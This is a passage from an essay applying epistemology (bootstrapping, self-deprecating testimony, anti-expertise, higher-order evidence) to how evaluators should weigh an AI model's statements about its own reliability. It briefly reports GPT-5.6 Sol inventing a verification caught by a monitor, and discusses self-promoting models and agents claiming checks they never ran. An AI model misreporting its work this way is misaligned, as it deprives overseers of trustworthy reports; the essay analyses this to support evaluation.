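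His main illustration is a jester called Giacomo, who arrives at the English court from Italy. The King has heard that Giacomo is a great seducer, but he knows the rumour comes from an unreliable source. He orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, which must be true if he is a seducer and convincingly invented if he is not. The penalty for disobedience is death, and Italian noblemen who know the truth are present to expose any disobedience. Giacomo is in fact a seducer, and the tales he tells all evening are true.

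On some theories, the King may believe the tales because their source is in fact truthful, and may deduce from them that the rumour is right. Titelbaum thinks this absurd, because nobody should be able to gain justification by arranging to receive favourable evidence, even if the evidence happens to be true. It would also give the King a strange motive to sit through the performance, because hearing it might turn a worthless rumour into a justified belief even though he already knows what he will hear. Elga's general rule fits this case: if someone knows with certainty what an adviser thinks, hearing the adviser's opinion should have no effect.

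An evaluator who reasons with probabilities cannot conduct an investigation that could raise their confidence in a claim but could not lower it. This is because the probability they give the claim beforehand has to equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is.

Titelbaum proves that a theory avoids the problem if it implies that people who lack justification for a claim can always tell that they lack it. On such a theory, if the King ended the evening without justification for believing the rumour, he could tell. He would remember that a true rumour would have given him justification, and he could infer that the rumour was false. But he knew beforehand that he would not end up justified in thinking it false, so he could work out in advance that he would end up justified in believing it. Someone who can be sure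 of having justification for a claim later already has it now, which contradicts the assumption that the King started with none. So on such a theory there can be no such investigation. Titelbaum tentatively suggests that part of what makes a check independent is that the person making it would be able to see a bad result.

### The jester beside a trained model

The comparison between the jester and a model trained to say it is reliable holds for several steps. The King begins with a worthless rumour, and an evaluator with a new model and no test results has little more evidence. The King then gives an order that covers both possibilities. A developer does much the same if it grades answers to "Are you honest?" by their wording alone, which rewards "Yes, I am honest" whether or not the model deceives people elsewhere. The King and the evaluator both then hear what they expected.

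Convincing detail does not make an assurance more credible if the source would supply it whether or not the assurance were true. A source ordered to sound convincing would add a story about wooing Lady Gwendolyn to a general boast. Similarly, a developer can reward a model for a thoughtful, modest account of its honesty as easily as for a plain yes. Claude Mythos Preview flagged the circularity of endorsing Anthropic's constitution every time it did so. If a badly trained model would have learned to add the same caveat, the caveat is no better as evidence than the endorsement.

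Unlike the King, who gave the order himself, most evaluators did not train the model they are judging. Titelbaum's conditions concern what the investigator knows, so a visitor to the court who has not heard about the order is not conducting a no-lose investigation and might reasonably believe the tales. But the visitor's ignorance does not make the tales any better at distinguishing seducers from other men, and the visitor should stop relying on them after learning of the order. Evaluators of Claude have had the chance to learn about its training, since Anthropic has explained how it uses the constitution there.

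A model is also far less certain to obey than the jester, who faces execution if he breaks character. Training only makes some replies more probable than others. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually did not endorse the constitution, and GPT-5.6 Sol withdrew its false claim of verification when challenged. Asking such a model about itself is an ordinary test rather than a no-lose investigation, because the answer might be bad. The test is probably weak, and experiments can measure how weak.

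The jester also knows the truth about himself, so the King could get an honest answer by withdrawing the order, promising him safety and asking again. But a model may have no information about how reliable it is on some subject, so it might have nothing better to report even without pressure to give a favourable answer.

The most serious flaw in the comparison is that the King's order has no effect on whether Giacomo is a seducer, whereas training a model to say it is honest may also make it honest. Suppose that half the models an evaluator might meet have had such training. Nine in ten of the trained models are honest, and 98 per cent of both the honest and the dishonest ones say they are honest. Half of the untrained models are honest, and 40 per cent of both the honest and the dishonest ones say they are honest. An evaluator who cannot tell whether a model had the training should put the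 probability that it is honest at 0.70 before it says so and 0.78 afterwards, because the statement is evidence that it had the training. An evaluator who already knows that the model had the training should put the probability at 0.90 both before and after.

In this example, the statement is useful only as evidence of the model's history, and the developer's documents would be better evidence. It is also useful only if the training made models more honest. If the training changed only what models say about themselves, the statement would help neither evaluator.

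A model that outputs only "I am reliable" differs from the jester in that his tales are about women, not his own truthfulness. It is closer to a dashboard light that Titelbaum mentions in a note, which is meant to indicate that all the dashboard lights are working reliably. He asks the reader to work out when such a light would itself count as reliable. If the light is stuck on, it is as useless as a thermometer's self-test light wired straight to the battery.

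The jester's tales are more like specific claims by an agent, such as that it opened the source, compared the figures and reran the test. A user infers from these claims that the agent was careful, but it may have learned to make them regardless of what it did. Still, both the tales and the claims can be checked against other evidence. The King would have done better to question the Italian noblemen, who knew about Giacomo, and an evaluator can read the agent's log.

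### Whether circular support can still justify

Alston himself thought that an epistemically circular argument can justify its conclusion. The argument that the senses are reliable needs justified premises, such as that there was a goldfinch at the window. On his view, someone who sees a goldfinch and has no strong reason to doubt their eyes is justified in believing that it is there. They don't first have to be justified in believing that eyesight is reliable, although they rely on it in practice. The premises can therefore be justified before the conclusion is, and can be used to justify it.

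He accepted that such arguments have limits. They cannot rationally persuade someone who seriously doubts the senses, because that person will doubt the premises too. Nor do they satisfy anyone who wants every premise defended. Defending the belief about the goldfinch would mean explaining why seeing a thing justifies believing in it. That explanation would soon require the reliability of the senses as a premise, making the argument circular in the ordinary way.

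Alston later became less comfortable with his own position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his complaint that a circular argument offers "a stone instead of bread", because one can also say of crystal-gazing that if it is reliable, its record can show that it is. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) builds on this complaint. People who ask whether their sources are reliable want to separate the good ones from the bad. Learning that the argument works if the source is good doesn't help them, since they were unsure whether the source is good.

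An evaluator is nearly always in that position. Even if Alston was right, a model's favourable assessment of its own work would justify trust only if the model were in fact reliable, and the evaluator could not tell from the assessment alone whether it was. The assessment is even less useful once the evaluator has a definite reason to doubt the model. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with a reason to think a source unreliable has a reason to doubt everything it produces, and more output from that source cannot remove the reason. After OpenAI's monitor detected GPT-5.6 Sol inventing a verification, a further assurance from the model could not have restored confidence in its checks.

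James Van Cleve objects to banning bootstrapping altogether, arguing that any theory that excludes it will be open to scepticism. Suppose that nobody can learn anything from a source until they know that it is reliable. To find out whether eyesight is reliable, people need facts to compare it with, and these have to come from eyesight or from another source, which must first pass the same test. People have only a few sources, so they soon have to return to one whose reliability they have not yet established, and they end up knowing nothing. Van Cleve also denies that it helps to say, as coherentists do, that beliefs support one another as a system. Roxanne could still go through the same steps, and would merely gain her knowledge of the fuel and of the gauge at the same moment.

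Titelbaum is willing to consider accepting some bootstrapping to avoid scepticism, but not no-lose investigations, and he describes theories that avoid both. In one of these, Crispin Wright's, people are entitled to rely on a few fundamental processes, such as perception, without evidence that those processes are reliable. They have this entitlement from the start, so they don't have to earn it by investigating. Wright does not extend it to fuel gauges, so Roxanne would need evidence that hers is reliable before she could learn anything from it.

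Alston calls a source "basic" if every good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source, and he thinks perception and memory are probably basic. Like a gauge, a language model is not basic if people can compare its answers with an answer key, a calculation or a log. An evaluator can therefore refuse to count a model's word as evidence of its own reliability and still trust their eyes and their arithmetic, without risking general scepticism. Van Cleve's warning would have more force in a field where nobody could check a model's answers except by asking that model, or others that learned from it.

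### Self-checks that can fail

A model can fail a test that uses only its own answers. An evaluator can ask the same question in two wordings, or ask for the probability that a treaty dates from before 1650 and later for the probability that it dates from 1650 or after. If the model answers 70 per cent and 50 per cent, the evaluator can tell without an answer key that at least one figure is wrong, because the two should add up to 100. Like Roxanne, the evaluator relies on a single source, but these tests can produce a bad result that the evaluator would see.

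Contradictory answers can put an upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions twice, in different words, and gets contradictory answers to 20 of them. At most one answer in each contradictory pair can be right, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong. The true number could be much higher, since the answers in the other 80 pairs may agree but be false. The evaluator also learns which questions to look up first.

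A pass usually provides less information than a failure. Suppose that a reliable model would pass a consistency test 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 60 per cent of the time. If the evaluator initially gives the model a 0.70 probability of being reliable, a pass raises it to 0.78 and a failure lowers it to 0.37. The pass is evidence of reliability only because an unreliable model would often have failed. If the developer then trains its models to be consistent without making them more accurate, unreliable models might pass 88 per cent of the time, and a pass would leave the probability at about 0.70.

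Lewis makes the corresponding point that immodesty helps more in choosing a method when fewer of the candidates have it. He tried this criterion on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had devised for predicting new cases from a sample. Suppose that each ball in an urn is black or white, and that the only ball drawn so far is white. To estimate the chance that another ball is white, a Carnap method adds some number of imaginary balls to the sample, half of each colour, and takes the proportion of white balls in the total. The estimate is two thirds with two imaginary balls and stays close to a half with a very large number, so the number of imaginary balls measures how cautious the method is.

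Lewis proved that, on a measure of accuracy that Carnap had used, exactly one method in the family is immodest, or recommends itself, for any given sample. Although only one method passes this test, it can still be a bad one. When every ball in the sample has the same colour, the method that passes is the one that adds no imaginary balls, and after one white ball it gives a probability of 1 that any other ball is white too. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable. He preferred to reject Carnap's measure of accuracy rather than give up the requirement of immodesty, which he still thought necessary for trust. A model whose answers never conflicted could be similarly overconfident, and an evaluator would need facts from outside the model to find out.

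## When a model says that it is unreliable

Suppose a model answers a question and adds, "Do not trust what I say." An evaluator who believes this warning only because the model gave it is trusting the model's word that its word should not be trusted. If the evaluator drops the belief for that reason, they no longer have any evidence that the model is unreliable. They go back to trusting it as they ordinarily would, which gives them a reason to believe the warning again.

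A blog post, *Self-Deprecating Testimony* (2006), raises this puzzle about people who say they are unreliable sources. It is milder than the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), because the statement can simply be true or false. Either a reliable source is misleading the hearer for once, or an unreliable one is being honest for once. According to the post, the statement seems not to indicate which is more likely. It rules out only a source that is always right and one that is always wrong.

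### How the loop arises

The loop arises if the evaluator gives each of the model's statements the same probability as the model's being reliable. If they start at 0.70, they give the model's warning that it is unreliable a probability of 0.70, which lowers the probability that it is reliable to 0.30. By the same rule, the warning then gets a probability of only 0.30, which raises the probability that the model is reliable back to 0.70. The figures alternate forever. Only 0.50 would be stable, and it would be the same for a model with an excellent record and one with a terrible record, so the rule must be wrong.

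The evaluator knows, without having to trust the model, that it produced the sentence. They can avoid the loop by starting from that fact and comparing how often reliable and unreliable models produce such sentences. In the earlier worked example, the model had a 0.70 chance of being reliable. Suppose that a reliable model would say it is unreliable 2 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 10 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so the probability that the model is reliable falls to about 0.32. The evaluator's confidence in the model's answer to a yes-or-no question falls from 0.815 to about 0.64.

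This lower trust is no reason to discount the warning. The 10 per cent figure already describes how unreliable models behave, so discounting the warning for unreliability would count that unreliability twice. Similarly, a smoke alarm's low-battery chirp is worth heeding even though the alarm is failing.

An evaluator can answer the blog post with the same figures. Before the model speaks, the probability that it is reliable and will make the admission is 0.70 × 0.02, or 0.014. The probability that it is unreliable and will make the admission is 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.030. After the admission, the model is therefore about twice as likely to be unreliable as reliable. The admission would leave the evaluator's opinion unchanged only if reliable and unreliable models made it equally often.

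If a model's good record had led an evaluator to put the probability that it is reliable at 0.95, the admission would lower that to 0.79. An admission can even raise trust if careful models mention their limits more often than careless ones do. If reliable models made the admission 10 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 5 per cent, the probability of reliability would rise from 0.70 to 0.82. The evaluator needs to get these rates from tests, because asking the model for them would mean relying on its word again.

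### Admissions that cover themselves

"Nothing I say is reliable" applies to itself, but "I often get dates wrong" does not, because it doesn't give a date. An evaluator can accept the second statement on the model's word without undermining their reason for accepting it. They could have good evidence both that the model describes its weaknesses accurately and that it often gets dates wrong.

Narrow admissions are usually more useful too. If a model says that it is weak on dates, the evaluator knows which answers to check and has little reason to doubt its answers about chemistry. A blanket warning lowers confidence in all the model's answers, including those it gets right nearly every time.

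Some statements can apply to themselves without contradiction. "About one in ten of my statements is wrong" could easily be true, and could itself be one of the correct statements. "Everything I say is false" cannot be true, since its truth would make it false. If it is false, the model must have said something true at some point, which evaluators would already expect.

### Random error and systematic reversal

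Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish two kinds of bad news about a person's faculties. An unreliable faculty does not track the truth very well, while an anti-reliable one tends to be wrong. They argue that the two call for very different responses. In philosophy, an anti-expert on a subject is someone whose beliefs about it are highly inaccurate.

A model's answers to yes-or-no questions are uninformative if it is right half the time, but if it is right only 10 per cent of the time, the evaluator can take the opposite of each answer and be right 90 per cent of the time. The worked example assumed that an unreliable model was right half the time. With 20 per cent instead, the model's admission that it is unreliable would lower confidence in its answer to 0.44, and the evaluator should lean slightly towards the opposite answer.

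Evaluators will rarely have grounds for believing the opposite of what a model says. Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, argues that anti-reliable people are extremely rare, because being consistently wrong on yes-or-no questions takes as much sensitivity to the evidence as being consistently right. People overestimate how common they are because someone who knows nothing scores close to zero on open questions, such as who the president is, though the same person would score about half on true-or-false questions. Piovarchy imagines a security guard who attends scientists' talks and believes the opposite of whatever they say. The guard's beliefs are informative only because the scientists are reliable.

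Anti-experts would also have to contradict themselves. The Danube is shorter than the Volga, so an anti-expert on rivers would have to say that the Danube is longer and, if asked, that the two are the same length. A model could still be anti-reliable on a narrow set of questions, such as a quiz about popular misconceptions. Reversing its answers helps less when the questions have more options. If it is right 10 per cent of the time on questions with four options, the three options it doesn't choose have an average probability of 30 per cent of being correct.

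It is harder to regard oneself as an anti-expert. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) retells Egan and Elga's story of Professor X, a geologist who studies the record of a Professor Z, concludes that Z is an anti-expert in geology, and then discovers that she is Z. She can't keep her geological views and merely add that they are mostly wrong, because her bad record is evidence against them. She should change them until she is no longer an anti-expert. Similarly, if a model says "the answer is yes, but my answers to such questions are usually the reverse of the truth" and has good evidence for the second part, it should have said no. An evaluator can treat a model as an anti-expert without paradox, because the evaluator is judging another's record, as Professor X thought she was.

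The pressure to correct oneself has limits. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people are sometimes more rational if they count themselves as anti-experts. Christensen imagines psychologists telling him that, like most people raised in his culture, he probably has a confidence of about one in 10,000 that he is the Messiah. He thinks that even if they are right, he should put the chance at less than one in a million. People can therefore reasonably judge that they are too confident of something. By the same reasoning, a model that says it is 90 per cent sure, but also says that it tends to be overconfident, need not be confused or insincere.

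### How an admission can raise trust in candour

So far, we have described the model's reliability with a single probability, but an admission of unreliability can lower trust in a model's competence while raising trust in its candour. For example, a model might be one of three types. The first is competent and candid. The second is often wrong but usually admits it when asked. The third, a self-promoting model, is wrong as often as the second but almost always claims to be reliable.

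| Type of model | Probability beforehand | Chance of admitting weakness | Probability after an admission | Probability after no admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and candid | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Incompetent and candid | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Self-promoting | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

After a model admits that it is unreliable, the probability that it is competent falls from 0.60 to about 0.15, while the probability that it is candid rises from 0.80 to about 0.98. If competent models answer 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and other models answer 50 per cent correctly, the evaluator's confidence in an answer should fall from 0.77 to 0.57.

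When a model admits that it is unreliable, the evaluator should give more weight to what it reports about its own work, because the admission is evidence that the model is candid. Suppose a candid model truthfully says whether it ran a test 95 per cent of the time, and a self-promoting one does so half the time. The admission then raises the probability of a truthful answer from 86 to 94 per cent. If a model says it is unreliable at chemistry, an evaluator could reasonably stop using it for chemistry and still rely on its account of which steps it skipped.

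The calculation assumes that incompetent models know they are incompetent. If the second type did not know this, it might admit weakness only 5 per cent of the time, as often as the competent type does. An admission would then raise the probability that the model is competent from 0.60 to 0.68, mainly by making the self-promoting type less likely.

The weight of an admission also depends on whether it was prompted. GPT-5.6 Sol admitted that nobody had verified its equation only after someone challenged it. Suppose that a self-promoting model would make such an admission half the time when challenged, and that the other two rates stay the same. An admission would then lower the probability that the model is candid from 0.80 to 0.66. A volunteered admission is better evidence of candour if self-promoting models rarely volunteer one.

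### Principles that undermine themselves

The conciliatory view tells people to move toward the opinions of respected advisers who disagree with them. It can produce a similar loop when the disagreement is about the view itself. In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) imagines Connie, who is 99 per cent confident that the view is correct. She meets Steadman, an equally good philosopher who is just as confident that people should stick to their own assessment of the evidence. Connie follows the conciliatory view, and her confidence in it drops to about 50 per cent.

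But she now thinks there is an even chance that Steadman is right, in which case she should have stayed at 99 per cent. Averaging the two answers gives about 75 per cent. She is now more confident in the conciliatory view, so she gives its answer more weight and drops to about 62 per cent, and so on. The philosopher Matt Weiner found that this process has a stable point. If Connie starts out certain, her confidence should be 1/2 under the conciliatory view and 1 under Steadman's. At a confidence of 2/3, the weighted average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1, which is 2/3 again.

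Christensen thinks something is wrong with this reasoning even if it settles on a stable value. The more likely Connie thinks the conciliatory view is, the more the calculation lowers her confidence in it. The rule that sent the evaluator back and forth between 0.70 and 0.30 has the same fault, since the more reliable the evaluator thought the model was, the less reliable they concluded it was.

Elga's exemption would let Connie remain certain of the conciliatory view while conciliating about almost everything else. Christensen accepts that the exemption is not arbitrary, but he finds it implausible. The conciliatory view rests on difficult philosophical arguments, and he knows that he makes mistakes in such arguments. To remain certain of the view while better philosophers disagreed, he would need to believe that he was immune to error on this topic or had been lucky, and he has no basis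 for believing either.

Christensen's own reply, like Littlejohn's, starts from the point that Connie can lose confidence in the conciliatory view and still follow it. The conflict arises only if we add a further principle, that people's beliefs should fit their opinions about which beliefs are rational. Christensen can't simply drop this principle, because it is much of the reason for conciliating. For example, a doctor who learns that she is badly sleep-deprived should lose confidence in her diagnosis because she now suspects that the evidence doesn't support it. Christensen concludes that both principles are genuine ideals that sometimes conflict, so someone in Connie's position may fall short of one of them whatever she believes.

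Some philosophers find an implication of this reply unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains that people who keep following a rule they doubt will hold beliefs whose rationality they doubt, and that the reply implies this can be rational. Knoks (2021) is more comfortable with the implication. In *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation*, he builds a formal model of conciliatory reasoning in which the advice to abandon the view and still conciliate is consistent, and he argues that this advice can be perfectly reasonable.

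An evaluator can weigh a model's admission without settling this dispute. Elga's argument concerns only fundamental methods, which no other method governs, and an evaluator can judge a model's statements using probability and measured rates. Connie has to decide how far to trust a rule partly by using that rule. An evaluator would be in a similar position if they relied on the model for everything, including interpreting its warnings.

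### Routine disclaimers

Chatbots commonly display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it is no evidence about whether any particular answer is right (its likelihood ratio is 1). A newcomer who thought that chatbots were never wrong may still learn something from the notice, but that information comes from the developer, who chose to display it, rather than from the model.

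Other disclaimers depend on the subject, which can make them look more informative than they are. Suppose a model adds "please consult a professional" to 90 per cent of its medical answers and 5 per cent of its history answers, regardless of whether the answer is right. It is right on 70 per cent of the medical questions and 90 per cent of the history questions. If an evaluator tests it on equal numbers of each, its answers will be right 71 per cent of the time with the disclaimer and 88 per cent without it. But the disclaimer only indicates that the question was probably medical, which the evaluator already knew. To find out whether a disclaimer helps predict if an answer is right, the evaluator has to compare answers to questions on the same subject and of similar difficulty.

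### Modesty that training rewards

People often believe admissions because they seem to go against the speaker's interest. Training can remove this reason for believing a model that says it is unreliable. If the people who grade the model's answers prefer modest ones, post-training will make modest statements more likely, regardless of how accurate the model is.

Suppose that such training adds 60 percentage points to both rates in the first example, so that a reliable model admits to being unreliable 62 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 70 per cent. The gap is still eight points, but the likelihood ratio is now 0.89. An admission now lowers the probability that the model is reliable from 0.70 to only 0.67, whereas before it lowered it to 0.32. An answer without an admission is now slightly stronger evidence than one with it, since it raises the probability to 0.75.

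Rewarding modesty can also hide a lack of candour. A self-promoting model gives whatever answers win approval, so it will call itself fallible if graders approve of modesty. If self-promoting models did so 80 per cent of the time, and the other two types in the table behaved as before, an admission of fallibility would lower the probability that the model being evaluated is candid from 0.80 to 0.54.

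An evaluator can ask a model to find the mistake in work that the evaluator knows is correct. If the model apologises and invents one, its admissions of error are partly a response to the question. Specific admissions are easier to check than general modesty. An evaluator can check "I never ran the second test" against the log, but "I may have made errors" is consistent with almost any log.

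## Higher-order evidence and level-splitting

Aisha is flying an unpressurized plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the dials and maps, does the calculation and concludes that she has. Her evidence does in fact make this about 99 per cent likely. Then she checks her altitude and realizes that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves the reasoner feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

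The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to introduce higher-order evidence, evidence about how well someone has judged or can judge the evidence. The risk of hypoxia is unrelated to how much fuel is in the tank, but it would seem reckless for Aisha to fly out over the Pacific as if she had not learned of that risk. A model's output "my reasoning on this is probably faulty" is also higher-order evidence, so the dispute about Aisha bears on how such an admission should affect an evaluator's confidence.

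Ordinary reasons for doubt work differently. Suppose someone believes that a wall is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. They should drop the belief, but it was reasonable until then. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, points out that higher-order evidence can also call into question whether a belief was ever justified. If Aisha is hypoxic, her belief may never have been justified.

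Higher-order evidence can also leave intact the support that the original evidence gives a conclusion. Christensen (2010), in a paper also titled *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines solving a simple puzzle. Given that all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, he concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. He then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong without noticing any impairment. The premises still guarantee his answer, but Christensen thinks it would be unreasonable to bet heavily on it.

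### Holding firm

One answer is that Aisha should dismiss the warning and stay 99 per cent confident. Thomas Kelly tentatively supported a view like this for disagreements between equally well-informed people, though he later adopted a more moderate one. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls the earlier view the "right-reasons view", because on that view what matters is whether the person judged the evidence correctly to begin with.

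Tal, in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*, argues that such warnings are always either misleading or superfluous. If Aisha calculated correctly, the warning is misleading about what her evidence supports. If she made a mistake, she already ought to believe something else given the dials and maps, so the warning is superfluous. She knows that one of these is true, though not which, so Tal thinks she should set the warning aside. He compares her to a traveller who is obliged to reach Rome and has accurate directions that she can easily follow. If someone offers her a second set, which may be quicker but may lead somewhere else, she would be wrong to swap.

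However, the traveller can follow her directions, while hypoxia casts doubt on whether Aisha can follow hers. Tal acknowledges this difference but replies that rationality requires people to believe what their evidence supports, not to do whatever makes them more likely to believe it. A good night's sleep would also help, but nobody is irrational merely for being short of sleep. On his view, lowering one's confidence after a warning is, like sleeping well, prudent but not rationally required.

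This concession removes much of the view's practical interest. Suppose 100 pilots at Aisha's altitude have all concluded that they have enough fuel, and 50 of them are right. According to Tal, the 50 who reasoned well should stay confident and the others should change their minds, but no pilot can tell which group they are in. If they all trust their calculations, 50 will run out of fuel over the ocean. A passenger deciding whether to board needs to know what it would be prudent to believe.

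Titelbaum reaches a similar position from the premise that epistemic akrasia is always irrational. Epistemic akrasia is holding a belief that one judges to be probably irrational, as Aisha would if she thought "I have enough fuel, but I probably shouldn't believe it". Titelbaum argues that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so rational people are never wrong about what rationality requires in their situation, though they may be unsure what their situation is. Tal builds on this argument to claim that the warning should not change even Aisha's opinion of her own reasoning. She avoids akrasia, but she has to believe that half of all pilots get this wrong at her altitude and that she got it right. Critics find this dogmatic, since her only reason to consider herself an exception is the calculation itself.

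### Splitting the levels

Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates and Timothy Williamson defend level-splitting. On this view, Aisha should stay confident about the fuel because the dials and maps support that confidence. She should also believe that her evidence may well not support it, because her altitude suggests this. Each belief fits the evidence that bears on it directly, but the view has the unwelcome consequence that akrasia is sometimes rational.

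Skipper's *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* divides Lasonen-Aarnio's argument into two stages. Lasonen-Aarnio first argues that anyone who thinks Aisha should lose confidence must hold that a belief is rational only if it comes from following correct rules and the believer has no evidence that it is flawed. She then argues that these conditions lead to conflicts with no satisfactory way out. In Aisha's case, one correct rule requires her to believe what the dials support, and another requires her to suspend judgement.

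The obvious repair, adding an exception to the original rule, leads to an endless series of exceptions. Under the amended rule, Aisha should believe what the dials support unless she has evidence that she has misapplied the original rule. But she could also get evidence that she has misapplied the amended rule, or that the amended rule is wrong, so it would need its own exception, as would each later version.

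Lasonen-Aarnio considers an "Über-rule", a term she takes from Christensen, which would give the rational response to every situation. By definition, no evidence could make it irrational to follow. She doubts that anyone could state it in finite terms, and it would be a poor guide if nobody could. Another option is to rank the rules so that the one about warnings overrides the one about dials. But the ranking is itself a rule, and Aisha might learn that it is mistaken or that hypoxic pilots misapply it. She would then need a further rule to decide whether to follow the ranking. The series either goes on forever or ends in a rule that no evidence can override.

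If some rule has to be beyond doubt, it is unclear why that can't be the simple rule about the dials. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational despite strong evidence that it is not. She adds that Aisha would still deserve criticism for ignoring the warning, because people who habitually ignore such warnings tend to form false beliefs.

Christensen accepts that Aisha faces a conflict but denies that this is a reason to ignore the warning. Keeping promises and relieving suffering are both good, but they can conflict, and even if one choice is best, breaking the promise is still a loss. Similarly, he thinks the best response to a warning like Aisha's is to lose confidence, even though she then fails to give good evidence the weight it deserves. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that calling one response best requires a ranking of the rules, which restarts the regress. Conee replies in *Higher-Order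 Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that her main argument does not apply to some theories on which higher-order evidence removes justification, though he thinks two other problems she raises threaten those theories too.

The regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete set of rules for rational belief. It is a much weaker reason to think that Aisha should be 99 per cent confident. She can know that answers reached at her altitude are right half the time without a rule for every possible doubt about that statistic.

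### Horowitz's objection

If Aisha may rationally keep her confidence on one flight, she may do so on every flight. Suppose she makes ten calculations at high altitude, stays 99 per cent confident in each conclusion and counts them all as correct. A pilot who was right half the time would get ten out of ten about once in a thousand attempts. Aisha could therefore conclude, without checking the tank, that she is almost certainly immune to hypoxia. Sophie Horowitz argues that level-splitting permits this kind of bootstrapping, which is as absurd as Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge.

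She also argues that level-splitting permits irrational action. In Tal's variant of one of her cases, a detective correctly concludes from the evidence that a suspect is guilty, then receives strong but misleading indications that the evidence points to the suspect's innocence. If the detective believes both that the suspect is guilty and that the evidence points to innocence, she has to conclude that the evidence is misleading. She then orders an arrest based on that same evidence.

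Defenders of level-splitting can agree that something is wrong with the detective. Alex Worsnip distinguishes the requirement that people's beliefs respond to the evidence from the requirement that their beliefs be coherent. He argues that misleading higher-order evidence can make it impossible to satisfy both. The detective responds to all her evidence but is incoherent. This explains why she seems irrational, but it gives her no better justification to offer the suspect's lawyer.

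### Revising, and the Independence principle

Christensen, Elga and Horowitz think that Aisha should lose confidence, dropping to about 50 per cent if she has no other information about her fuel. To defend this, they have to block an argument she could use to restore her confidence. She might reason that the dials show she has enough fuel, that she concluded this, and that hypoxia has therefore not affected her. Every step could be correct, but she would be relying on the same reasoning that hypoxia may have impaired. The Independence principle rules this out by requiring her to assess her reliability without that reasoning.

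Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, develops the principle with a puzzle about birthdays. A reliable source tells Alicia that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla or both of the twins, Layla and Lola, were born in May. Alicia correctly concludes, with 99 per cent confidence, that Karla was born in May only if Layla was. She then learns that someone had drugged her before she started. People who take the drug and become confident about such a problem are wrong 30 per cent of the time. Alicia has the same record from taking it at parties, even when she felt perfectly clear-headed. Christensen thinks her confidence should fall to about 70 per cent.

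She gets this figure by treating herself as a measuring device and asking how likely the conclusion is to be true, given that someone in her condition reached it with high confidence. The answer can also be higher than the original confidence. For example, a hiker who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain should raise that estimate if she learns that she tends to be too optimistic about the weather.

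It is harder to specify what Alicia or Aisha should set aside. Suppose two friends equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. One knows that the other is bad at sums with sevens, and the bill contains three sevens. It would be silly to ignore this. Christensen therefore asks people to set aside what the evidence directly implies about the answer, but to keep facts about the evidence and the reasoning that affect how reliable the reasoning is likely to be.

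Elga supports a similar principle with the example of a horse race. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch the finish, and each thinks a different horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident of being right, the disagreement alone would be evidence that this person is the better judge, which Elga finds absurd. An evaluator would make the same mistake by marking a model wrong whenever it disagreed with the evaluator's own answers.

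Kelly objects that Independence makes rationality too easy to achieve. If a pilot who botched the calculation and one who did it perfectly both dropped to 50 per cent confidence, they would seem equally rational. Christensen replies that the pilot who got every step right is still more rational, even if both end with the same confidence. Another worry is that nobody could trust anything if they had to defend all their reasoning independently. Christensen and Katia Vavova answer that people should revise their beliefs when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, rather than whenever they lack independent reason to trust themselves. Aisha's altitude gives her such a reason.

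Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield point out that a perfect reasoner would do better to ignore these warnings, because the original evidence tends to lead her towards the truth and the warning can only lead her away. Schoenfield explains why revising still seems right by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who has to leave the house at 10.30, but always runs late, should plan to leave at 10. Similarly, a pilot should plan to believe exactly what the dials support if she will carry out that plan perfectly, but if she knows that she may not, she should plan to lose confidence. The distinction also explains much of the appeal of holding firm, which is good advice for anyone certain to follow it correctly.

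### The unmarked clock

A principle called Rational Reflection gives a precise form to the idea that akrasia is irrational. Let Cr(A) be someone's actual confidence in a claim A, and Pr(A) the confidence that it would be rational for them to have. The principle is:

Cr(A given that Pr(A) = n) = n

If someone supposes that the rational confidence in a claim is 60 per cent, they should, on that supposition, be 60 per cent confident in it. If they are unsure what is rational, they should take an average. In *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, Skipper gives the example of someone who thinks 60 and 80 per cent are equally likely to be the rational figure and should therefore be 70 per cent confident.

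Williamson's unmarked clock seems to be a counterexample. Greco discusses a version in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* in which the clock has an unmarked face and a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A viewer can reliably place the hand to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, her evidence is that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. If it is at 52, her evidence is that it is somewhere from 51 to 53. She knows this about her eyesight, but she can't know exactly what her evidence is, because if she knew it was "52 to 54", she could deduce that the hand was at 53.

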